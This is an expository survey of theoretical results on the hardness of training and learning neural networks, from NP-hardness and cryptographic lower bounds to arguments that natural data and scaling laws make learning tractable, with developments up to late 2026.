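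Baum proposed a more general way around the proofs, which is to let the learning algorithm add units during training. Honavar objected that Judd's measure of difficulty did not account for regularities in the data, such as those that distinguish a picture of a connected shape from a pattern of random dots.

### Modern units and approximate answers

Backpropagation needs units whose output changes gradually, so a theorem about threshold units does not directly apply to the networks that connectionists were training. *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) proved the first hardness result for a three-unit network with a continuous function instead of a threshold. Many recent networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

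*Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. A single ReLU is hard to train only when no weights fit the data perfectly, because linear programming can find a perfect fit if one exists. With two or more ReLUs in a hidden layer, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. Some papers had credited Blum and Rivest with proving that ReLU networks are hard to train, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues could not see how to derive this from the 1988 theorem and proved it separately.

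This also rules out approximation algorithms that guarantee an error of at most ten times the lowest possible, or any other multiple of it. When a perfect fit exists, the lowest error is 0, and any multiple of 0 is 0, so such an algorithm would have to find a perfect fit.

Training is easier if the algorithm may exceed the lowest possible error by a fixed amount ε. For a single ReLU with bounded weights and data, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in 2^(O(1/ε²)) time multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of inputs and examples. This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. They also argue that no algorithm can do much better, under two assumptions that each imply the exponential-time hypothesis. That hypothesis was refuted in 2026, which removes the support for this lower bound on running time but does not affect the NP-hardness results.

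Reducing the number of inputs does not make the problem tractable either. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that finding a perfect fit is NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and only two inputs, such as the coordinates of a point on a map. They arrange the data so that the network must build long, flat-topped ridges, each requiring four ReLUs. The direction of each ridge encodes a choice in a logical puzzle, and the ridges fit all the points only if the choices solve the puzzle.

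This proof works only if the number of ReLUs can grow. If the number of inputs d and the number of ReLUs k are both fixed, an earlier algorithm by Arora and colleagues finds the best weights for m examples in roughly 2ᵏ · m^(dk) steps, which is polynomial in m. But with two inputs, four ReLUs and 1,000 examples, this is about 10²⁵ steps. There must also be fewer ReLUs than examples, since a network with at least as many ReLUs as examples can fit any consistent data. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) notes that theorists still know relatively little about which restrictions make optimal training tractable.

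### Weights with infinitely many digits

If weights can be any real numbers, optimal training may be even harder than the problems in NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that optimal training is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class of such problems, called the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), contains NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger. Finding the smallest square that holds eleven unit squares without overlap is another problem of this form. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that mathematicians had only narrowed the square's side length to between about 3.788 and 3.878.

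Their proof uses a specially designed architecture, which they acknowledge as a limitation. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removes this limitation by using a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs, with every possible connection between neighbouring layers. Some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights, which no computer can store digit by digit. With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP.

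Real computers round their numbers. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) show in *Why ReLU?* that if the weights must be fractions that fit in a reasonable number of bits, training a ReLU network of any depth is NP-complete, so the additional difficulty disappears. It remains for units that apply a polynomial such as x². Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so after 40 layers a number can be about a trillion times as long as it was at the start. For deep networks of this kind, computing even one chosen bit of the gradient, which backpropagation follows, is at least as hard as any problem in NP. A ReLU network's gradient takes only polynomial time to compute, but following it does not guarantee the best weights.

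### From fitting examples to learning

All these theorems are about finding weights for a given architecture, either those with the lowest error on the training examples or ones that reach a stated error. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every set of examples, including sets that encode logical puzzles. They do not directly concern performance on new samples, which is usually the purpose of training.

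Judd argued that memorising and generalising are connected, because a network that cannot memorise its training data adequately cannot generalise from it either. PAC learning gives a more precise connection. If the distribution draws each of the 407 examples from the set-splitting instance with equal probability, a rule that errs on even one of them has an error of at least 1/407. A PAC learner with ε = 1/500 that had to output weights for the three-unit network would therefore have to fit all 407 examples, and so solve the puzzle, whenever a solution existed. No polynomial-time learner can do this for every instance unless NP is contained in BPP.

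The argument applies only to proper learning, in which the rule must have a prescribed form. A learner that may answer with a different kind of network can have a much easier task, as the XOR example illustrates. Froese and Hertrich note that improper learning, or assumptions about the distribution, can often overcome hardness results like theirs. However, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest architecture is also NP-hard.

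Improper learning can also be hard, but proving this requires a different assumption. Goel and colleagues cite a proof for networks with one hidden layer in which the number of ReLUs grows, however slowly, with the number of inputs. The proof assumes, as cryptographers do, that certain problems are hard on average. They point out that if the hardness of improper learning followed from P ≠ NP alone, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes built on top of NP, would collapse to a finite number of levels. Most theorists think this is unlikely. The Ingenia Theorem can rely on NP-hardness because it limits the length of the program.

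## Functions that no model can learn if cryptography is secure

A proof that proper learning is hard may not apply if the learner can give its answer in another form. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if it has white gills and a ring, or if it has a bulb and no smell. Rules of this kind, two lists of conditions joined by "or", are NP-hard to learn if the answer must have the same form. But the rule is equivalent to four conditions that must all hold: white gills or a bulb, white gills or no smell, a ring or a bulb, and a ring or no smell. A learner can treat every pair of conditions joined by "or" as a single feature and use the fast striking-out method for conjunctions.

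Pitt and Valiant pointed out in 1988 that a learning problem can be hard when the answer must take one form but easy when it may take another. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, conclude that a learning problem remains unresolved until someone finds an efficient algorithm or proves that the problem is hard whatever form the answer takes. They call such a hardness result representation-independent. It applies to every rule that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, including neural networks of any design and feasible size.

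### Functions that look random without the key

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) gives the basic example, a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions with one for each secret key. Anyone who has the key k can quickly compute f_k(x) for any input x. Someone without the key may ask for the outputs at inputs of their choice, but no polynomial-time test can tell these outputs from those of a truly random function, whose output at each input is an independent coin flip.

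The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string to twice its length so that no efficient test can tell the result from a random string. The computation of f_k(x) starts by applying the generator to the key and keeping the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, chooses again according to the second bit, and repeats this for each remaining bit. A 128-bit input takes only 128 steps, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible paths.

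Suppose now that a polynomial-time algorithm L could learn any such function from random samples well enough to predict one bit of its output with 51% accuracy. L could then serve as a test for randomness. Take a box that contains either a pseudorandom function or a truly random one, and proceed as follows:

1. Ask the box for its outputs on random inputs, and train L on them.
2. Test the rule that L produces on 106,000 fresh random inputs.
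3. Answer "pseudorandom" if the rule is right more than 50.5% of the time, and "random" otherwise.

If the function is truly random, its output on a new input is independent of the training data. Any rule is therefore right half the time on average, and by Hoeffding's inequality its score exceeds 50.5% with probability at most 1%. If the function is pseudorandom, L's rule has an accuracy of at least 51%, and its score is 50.5% or below with probability at most 1%. The test therefore distinguishes the two cases, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so L cannot exist.

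As with the 1,000-bit programs, the obstacle is computing time rather than data. For 128-bit keys, 1,867 samples are enough for an error of 5% and a failure chance of 1%, but a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

### Breaking RSA with a learning algorithm

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If any one-way function exists, then pseudorandom functions also exist, and therefore no efficient algorithm can learn every logic circuit of polynomial size. In work first presented in 1989, Kearns and Valiant asked whether much simpler classes of functions are also unlearnable.

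The argument starts from public-key encryption. Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Bob uses the procedure to write to her, and Eve intercepts his messages. Since the procedure is public, Eve can encrypt messages of her own and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are training examples for the decryption function, so if Eve could learn that function from them, she could read Bob's messages. A short rule for decryption exists, because Alice's key provides one.

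The RSA cryptosystem shows how this works. Suppose Alice's secret primes are 3 and 11. She publishes their product, N = 33, and an exponent, e = 3. To send the number 5, Bob computes 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder on division by 33, which is 26. Because Alice knows the primes, she can compute a private exponent, 7. She then divides 26⁷ by 33 and gets the remainder 5, the original message. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to decrypt the message using only N and e.

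Kearns and Valiant turn this into a learning problem with yes/no answers. Each input contains a ciphertext together with N and e, and the label is whether the message was odd. Learning to predict the label is enough to break the system, because Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that anyone who can guess this bit noticeably better than chance can recover the whole message.

Decryption by repeated multiplication is still too complicated for the simplest classes, so Kearns and Valiant include in each input the results of repeatedly squaring the ciphertext. In the example, these results begin with 26, 16 and 25, the remainders of 26, 26² and 26⁴. Eve can compute them herself, so they do not help her. Alice's exponent is 1 + 2 + 4, so a decryption circuit only has to multiply these three numbers, which gives 10,400, and take the remainder, 5. With 1,024-bit primes, each input is about 4.2 million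 bits long.

A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this last step, and so can a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers, which is a simple kind of neural network. Using an earlier reduction, Kearns and Valiant extend the result to finite automata, machines that read an input one symbol at a time and have a limited number of internal states. A polynomial-time algorithm that could learn any of these three classes even slightly better than chance would break RSA, factor certain products of two primes, and recognise which numbers are squares modulo N.

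### Lattices and half-spaces

A large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, so cryptographers have looked for other hard problems. Many of these concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. A lattice may be described by long, skewed steps between its points. The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest step between two different points, and even an approximate answer seems hard to find.

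In *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov (2006) used lattices to extend the result to a class close to Blum and Rivest's three-unit network. A half-space is the set of inputs for which one threshold unit outputs 1, and an intersection of half-spaces is the set for which several units all output 1. Klivans and Sherstov proved that learning intersections of n^ε half-spaces in n dimensions, for any constant ε above zero, would solve lattice problems that theorists believe are hard. With ε = 1/2 and 10,000 dimensions, for example, that is 100 half-spaces.

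The proof relies on Oded Regev's encryption schemes, which are secure on average as long as lattice problems are hard to solve in the worst case. This is a weaker assumption than average-case hardness.

Blum and Rivest's network is too small for this proof. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the intersection of two half-spaces when it may choose the form of its answer, as Tiegel (2026) notes in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*.

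### Small networks on ordinary inputs

The inputs in these proofs are ciphertexts or other specially constructed strings, and learning might be easy when the inputs are less unusual. Theorists have therefore studied Gaussian inputs, in which each number is drawn independently from a bell curve. The learner knows this distribution in advance and can exploit it.

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, start from a simple generator. It has n secret bits and a public list of small groups of those bits, such as bits 4, 17 and 88. The generator applies the same fixed rule to each group and outputs one bit per group. Daniely and Vardi assume that for some such rules, no efficient test can distinguish the output from coin flips, even when the output is much longer than the secret.

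The proof has the same form as the one for pseudorandom functions. The instructions are the inputs, and the output bits are the labels. If the labels come from the generator, a small formula fits all of them, so a learner would do well on held-out examples, whereas no rule does better than chance if the labels are coin flips.

Daniely and Vardi move from bits to Gaussian inputs by encoding each bit as the sign of a number. They draw the number's size from the bell curve and make it positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. If the bits are random, the result is ordinary Gaussian noise. A ReLU network can compute the signs except when a number is very close to zero, because its output is continuous. The target network therefore outputs 0 when any number is that close to zero. Learning this network would mean learning the hidden function of the signs.

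This takes three layers of ReLUs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number to two by using a more efficient conversion and assuming instead that Learning with Rounding is hard. Suppose the secret in that problem is the list (3, 5, 1), and a sample contains the public list (7, 2, 9). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 40, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 16. The label shows only which quarter of the range from 0 to 15 contains this remainder. If it gave the exact remainder, ordinary algebra could recover the secret from a modest number of samples.

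Chen and colleagues rule out an error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so a learner might still achieve a rough fit. They also prove a result without unproved assumptions, but it applies only to algorithms that use averages over the data rather than individual samples. Most methods with proven guarantees for neural networks are of this type.

Even a single neuron can be hard to learn if its output oscillates. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies the function cos(2πγ w·x), where w is an unknown direction and γ is a known frequency of at least 2√d for d inputs. With 100 inputs, the output completes at least 20 cycles whenever the weighted sum w·x changes by one standard deviation. If the labels contain a little noise, predicting them even slightly better than a trivial guess is as hard as approximating the shortest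 vector in a lattice in the worst case.

The hardness result depends on the noise. Without it, Song and colleagues can recover w in polynomial time from d + 1 samples, using a standard algorithm for simplifying lattices. Earlier work had shown that gradient-based methods fail on such functions even without noise, so the failure of the usual training methods does not prove that a problem is intractable.

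| Source | Hard to learn | Inputs | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Boolean formulas, finite automata, shallow threshold circuits | Ciphertexts and their repeated squares | Inverting RSA, or factoring, or recognising squares modulo N |
| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of n^ε half-spaces | Specially constructed bit strings | Worst-case lattice problems |
| Daniely and Vardi | ReLU networks with three layers | Gaussian | Distinguishing the output of a local generator from random bits |
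| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Gaussian | Learning with Rounding |
| Song and colleagues | One cosine unit with slightly noisy labels | Gaussian | Worst-case lattice problems, even for quantum computers |

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the approach of Song and colleagues to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, again with a small amount of noise.

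### Why the proofs do not start from NP-hardness

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, while P ≠ NP implies only that some problems are hard in the worst case. A proof that learning is hard would therefore be more secure if it relied only on P ≠ NP. *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, 2008) explains why the usual techniques are unlikely to yield such a proof when the learner may output any efficient rule.

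Suppose a reduction turns each logical formula into a program that generates training examples, and uses a learner's answer to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The program computes each example, an input x and its label y, from random bits. Suppose also that one-way functions do not exist. Then an efficient algorithm can take a new x, find random bits that would have produced it, and compute y from those bits. If some rule fits all the examples, each x has only one possible label, so the computed label is correct. This algorithm can therefore replace the learner, and the reduction can use it to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

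Reversing a function in this way works for most formulas but not all, so the argument shows that such a reduction would turn any problem in NP that is hard on average into a one-way function. That would be a major breakthrough in cryptography. If the reduction were of the most direct kind, like the earlier NP-hardness proofs for learning that Applebaum and colleagues knew of, the polynomial hierarchy would also collapse to its second level.

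Applebaum and colleagues could not rule out proofs whose reductions call the learner many times and choose each new data set based on the earlier answers. The argument is consistent with Hirahara's theorem, because the backward computation may need a longer program than Hirahara's size limit allows.

### The assumptions in 2026

AI systems have found new attacks on cryptography, but no published attack had refuted any of the assumptions in the table by early December 2026. In July, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme based on lattices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of operations needed to attack one version of HAWK fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. The attack still takes exponential time and does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

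On 30 November, Anthropic released four more papers on lattices by an internal Claude model. One gives a quantum attack on two encryption standards, but *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack for ordinary computers and no improved quantum attack on lattices with less structure. The second finding matters most here because the learning results rely on general lattices, which lack the extra structure that makes the standards efficient.

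There may be other attacks that are not yet public. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems. Government agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

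Theorists still use these assumptions. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) relies on both lattice problems and local generators, and describes refuting its lattice assumption as a potential "major breakthrough". Others are finding alternatives. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) uses any one of three assumptions to construct pseudorandom functions that polynomial-size Boolean formulas can compute. Breaking RSA would therefore not make Boolean formulas learnable. All polynomial-size circuits could be learnable only if one-way functions do not exist.

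### Ciphers and human behaviour

These theorems imply that even if a small network fits the data perfectly and the inputs are plain Gaussian noise, there may be no feasible way to find a rule that predicts accurately. So no architecture powerful enough to represent such functions can be guaranteed to always train successfully.

But people cannot learn these functions either. Someone who studied a million RSA ciphertexts, each marked "odd" or "even", would be in Eve's position and do no better than chance on the next one. A machine that also fails at this task has not fallen short of human ability. A person or a computer can decrypt the ciphertexts if given the key and the instructions.

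The theorems would separate humans from machines only if human behaviour itself contained such a function, with a key hidden in the brain. The brain could compute one, since small circuits are enough and people sometimes carry out encryption algorithms by hand, but this does not show that ordinary behaviour resembles a cipher. No one without the key can predict a pseudorandom function better than chance, whereas people can often guess how a friend will answer a question or whether a stranger will stop at a red light.

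A defender of the intractability argument could reply that people can predict one another because evolution built the same key into every human brain. A machine would not have this key and would have to learn it from behaviour, as Eve does. This position is coherent, but the cryptographic theorems are not evidence for it. It also implies that a machine trained only on records of behaviour should predict people no better than chance wherever the hidden function determines what they do.

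The function would also have to affect a large share of behaviour. Suppose it determined a yes/no response in one situation out of 100, and a machine guessed in those cases but matched people in all others. The machine would still be right 99.5% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard. Functions of this kind would support that claim only if they governed nearly everything people do.

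## The case that natural data make learning tractable

Critics of the intractability argument can accept every theorem described so far. They hold that hard instances exist but that photographs, sentences and ordinary human behaviour are not among them. A learner that fails on encrypted shares of a secret may still do well on the data that developers use. To defend this position, critics have to say which properties of data help a learner and show that natural data have them.

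### Hard problems that computers solve every day

Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, a problem known as SAT, is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers to look for errors in chip designs and software. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that modern solvers can handle many very large industrial formulas but fail on most random ones, even when these are smaller. SAT competitions put the two kinds of formula in separate tracks.

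One proposed explanation is community structure. The variables in an industrial formula tend to form clusters, with many clauses inside each cluster and few between clusters. But Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that SAT is still NP-hard for formulas with this property. For example, any hard formula can be copied 100 times, with new variables each time. The result has 100 clusters with no links between them, but it is satisfiable exactly when the original is. Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas from a generator that imitates industrial ones, and suggested that real industrial formulas have some other helpful structure that the generator misses.

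The simplex method is another example. It solves linear programs, such as finding the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements, by moving from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which a standard version visits exponentially many corners.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained why users rarely meet such problems. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst possible input, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the analyst calculates the average running time over the noise. By this measure the simplex method takes polynomial time, because the bad cases depend on exact values that even a little noise disrupts.

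Their first bound was proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, for d variables, n constraints and noise of size σ. With 100 variables, 200 constraints and σ = 0.01, this is about 10³⁶⁸ moves, ignoring constant factors. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) proves a bound that gives about 60 million moves for the same problem. Engineers had used the method for half a century before theorists could explain its speed, and theorists needed another quarter of a century to prove a realistic bound.

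These precedents show that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how an algorithm will perform on a particular source of problems, but they are imperfect analogies for learning. Other algorithms solve linear programming in polynomial time even in the worst case, so Klee and Minty had found a flaw in one method rather than a hard problem. Industrial formulas describe devices that engineers designed to be manageable, but human behaviour was not designed that way. Noise can also make learning harder rather than easier, as with the cosine functions of Song and colleagues, which are hard to learn only when the labels are noisy.

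### Functions built from small parts

A popular explanation for the success of neural networks is that natural tasks break down into simpler ones. Poggio and colleagues (2016) developed this idea for networks with many layers in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*. The "curse" is the exponential growth in the resources needed as the number of inputs rises.

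In *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of this argument. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it consists of a polynomial number of parts, each of which depends on only a few variables. Finding the largest of 1,000 numbers is an example, because it takes only 999 comparisons of two numbers each. To approximate such functions with an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ weights, while a deep network whose connections match the parts needs only about dε⁻². For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, these formulas give ten billion weights for the network with one hidden layer and 1,000 for the deep network.

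This theorem is about representation, and it applies very widely. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a circuit of small gates can compute it. If human cognition is tractable, it has this property too. The pseudorandom functions of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali also have it, yet no efficient algorithm can learn them. Compositional sparsity is therefore not enough to make natural tasks learnable, and Danhofer and colleagues accept that learning requires some further structure.

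They give the example of staircase functions. Suppose that each of 100 inputs is +1 or −1 at random, and that the output is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

The learner is not told which ten inputs matter or in what order. It can first check each input for a correlation with the output, and only x₁ will show one. It can then multiply x₁ by each of the other 99 inputs and find that only x₁x₂ shows a correlation. Repeating this until it has found all ten inputs takes 955 checks. If the output were only the last term, no product of fewer than ten inputs would show any correlation, and a learner that relied on correlations would have to search through 17 trillion groups of ten.

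Each correct step in a staircase improves the predictions, but with a well-designed cipher, a key that has half its bits right predicts no better than a random one. Critics need to show that partial progress on natural data improves predictions, as it does with a staircase.

### Measuring the benefit of hierarchy

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) designed artificial data to measure how much a hierarchy helps learning. In their Random Hierarchy Model, a class such as "portrait" breaks down into a group of s features, such as a face, a body and a background. Each feature breaks down into s smaller features, and so on for L levels. At each level, each item has m interchangeable forms, which they call synonyms. The network receives only the lowest-level features and the name of the class.

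Suppose there are eight classes, groups of two, and eight synonyms for everything. With three levels, each example is a string of eight symbols, and there are about 17 million possible examples. In the experiments, deep networks needed roughly the number of classes times mᴸ samples, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. A fourth level would raise the number of possible examples to about 3 × 10¹⁴ but the samples needed to only 32,768. With these settings, the number of samples needed grows as the cube of the input length. Networks with one hidden layer needed samples in proportion to the number of possible examples, which grows exponentially with input length.

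Deep networks succeed because synonyms have the same correlations with the class. With enough samples to detect these correlations, the network learns to treat synonyms alike. In the example, this amounts to replacing each pair of symbols with a single symbol, which halves the length of the problem, and the process can then repeat at the next level. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues tested this by swapping synonyms in the input of trained networks. The hidden layers stopped responding to the swaps once the networks had been trained on about as many samples as they needed to learn the task.

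The evidence for the formula was originally experimental and heuristic. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep networks can learn this kind of data. The proof requires a condition on the hierarchy, without which learning may be difficult even for deep networks. The random rules in the model tend to create useful correlations, but a hierarchy could have rules that hide them, as the product of ten inputs does. The model also assumes that every group of symbols has only one meaning, whereas natural language is full of ambiguity.

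Natural data may also help because they sometimes show intermediate steps. According to Danhofer and colleagues, any function computable in polynomial time becomes learnable if the learner gets examples of what each small part does. Eve could not learn to decrypt Alice's messages from ciphertexts and answers alone, but she could if Alice also published her intermediate steps. Textbooks, proofs and computer code contain many such steps. The samples in AI-by-Learning pair a situation with a behaviour and leave out everything the brain did in between.

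### Low dimension and simplicity

A colour photograph may consist of 150,000 numbers, but almost all combinations of that many numbers look like static. Real photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible combinations. The number of independent directions of variation within that part is its intrinsic dimension. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 for ImageNet, a collection of some ten million labelled images.

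In the standard theory, the number of samples needed depends on the ratio of the data's intrinsic dimension to the smoothness of the function to be learned, measured by its number of bounded derivatives. Halving the error multiplies the number of samples by roughly 2 to the power of this ratio. With a dimension of 50 and one bounded derivative, that is a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With ten bounded derivatives the factor is only 32, but Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues consider such smoothness unrealistic. They add that methods simpler than deep networks can also exploit low dimension and smoothness, so these properties do not explain why deep networks do better.

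Goldblum and colleagues (2023) propose in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that real problems are simple and that neural networks have an inductive bias towards simple answers. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A program of a few words can print a million zeros, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be compressed by more than ten bits. Real data sets can usually be compressed by much more than that.

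Their experiments support the claim about networks. Architectures designed for image recognition could compress data from unrelated fields, and language models tended to generate simple sequences even with random weights. These results are a reason to discount the No Free Lunch theorems, which treat all possible problems as equally likely.

However, simplicity mainly reduces the number of samples a learner needs. The outputs of a pseudorandom function have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the key can print them all. Yet no efficient learner can find that program. Simplicity therefore explains fast learning only if natural data follow rules that are easy to find as well as short.

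### Learning curves of language models

Measurements on real text avoid the need to guess its structure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how they score the model. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test text, then average the results. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

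As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes, the loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation. The best-known formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A, B and the exponents α and β come from fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. The Chinchilla team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

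Halving the data term B/D^β requires multiplying D by 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so halving its data term would take about 17 trillion, and halving it again would take about 200 trillion. Halving the size term takes about 7.7 times as many weights. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation.

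Such estimates are sensitive to the fitting method. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla data and put β at about 0.37, which reduces the factor of 12 to about 6.5.

These data requirements are large, but they grow polynomially. Reducing the data term to a value x takes a number of tokens proportional to (1/x)^(1/β), or about (1/x)^3.6 with the original exponent. If the term shrank only in proportion to 1/ln D, halving it would require squaring the amount of data, so a developer with a trillion tokens would need 10²⁴. Over the range that developers have measured, there is no sign that data requirements grow this fast.

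But the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues describes how the resources needed for learning grow with n, the length of the situations, even if the machine only has to do slightly better than chance. A scaling law instead describes how the resources grow as the average error falls on one fixed source of text. The resources needed could be polynomial in the error and still exponential in n.

An average loss can also hide hard cases. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a yes/no answer that no feasible learner can predict. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 on each of these tokens, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. A fitted curve would include this amount in E, where it would be indistinguishable from genuine randomness in the text.

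### Scaling in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models, all measured on a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

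Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that the test set is small. The chart plots loss against dates, so it does not test a scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against computation.

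Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives an example from his data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

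Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, and Radar Digital reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the 90-fold increase in computation from the Chinchilla example would no longer be needed after two and a half years. The same progress would achieve little against an exponential barrier. If each extra bit of input doubled the computation needed for learning, a sixfold annual improvement would allow inputs to grow by fewer than three bits a year.

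Much of this progress may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of published training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, because these have room for a lot of useless material.

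Developers select their training data, which complicates the idea that natural data are easy to learn from. One 2019 data set contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were training classifiers to pick out the text that would most improve a model. A hardness theorem is about whether any method can learn a fixed distribution, but developers can replace the distribution with one that is easier to learn from. Doing so helps them build a capable system, but it helps less if they want a system that behaves as people do, because the filtered text is a less faithful record of human behaviour.

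### Defining "easy" in advance

The main objection to this position is that it may be circular. If "benign" data are just the data that machines have managed to learn, then calling natural data benign doesn't explain why the machines succeeded or predict whether they will learn the next task. Van Rooij and colleagues could also reply that the machines have learned only an easy part of human behaviour, which is what they mean by a decoy.

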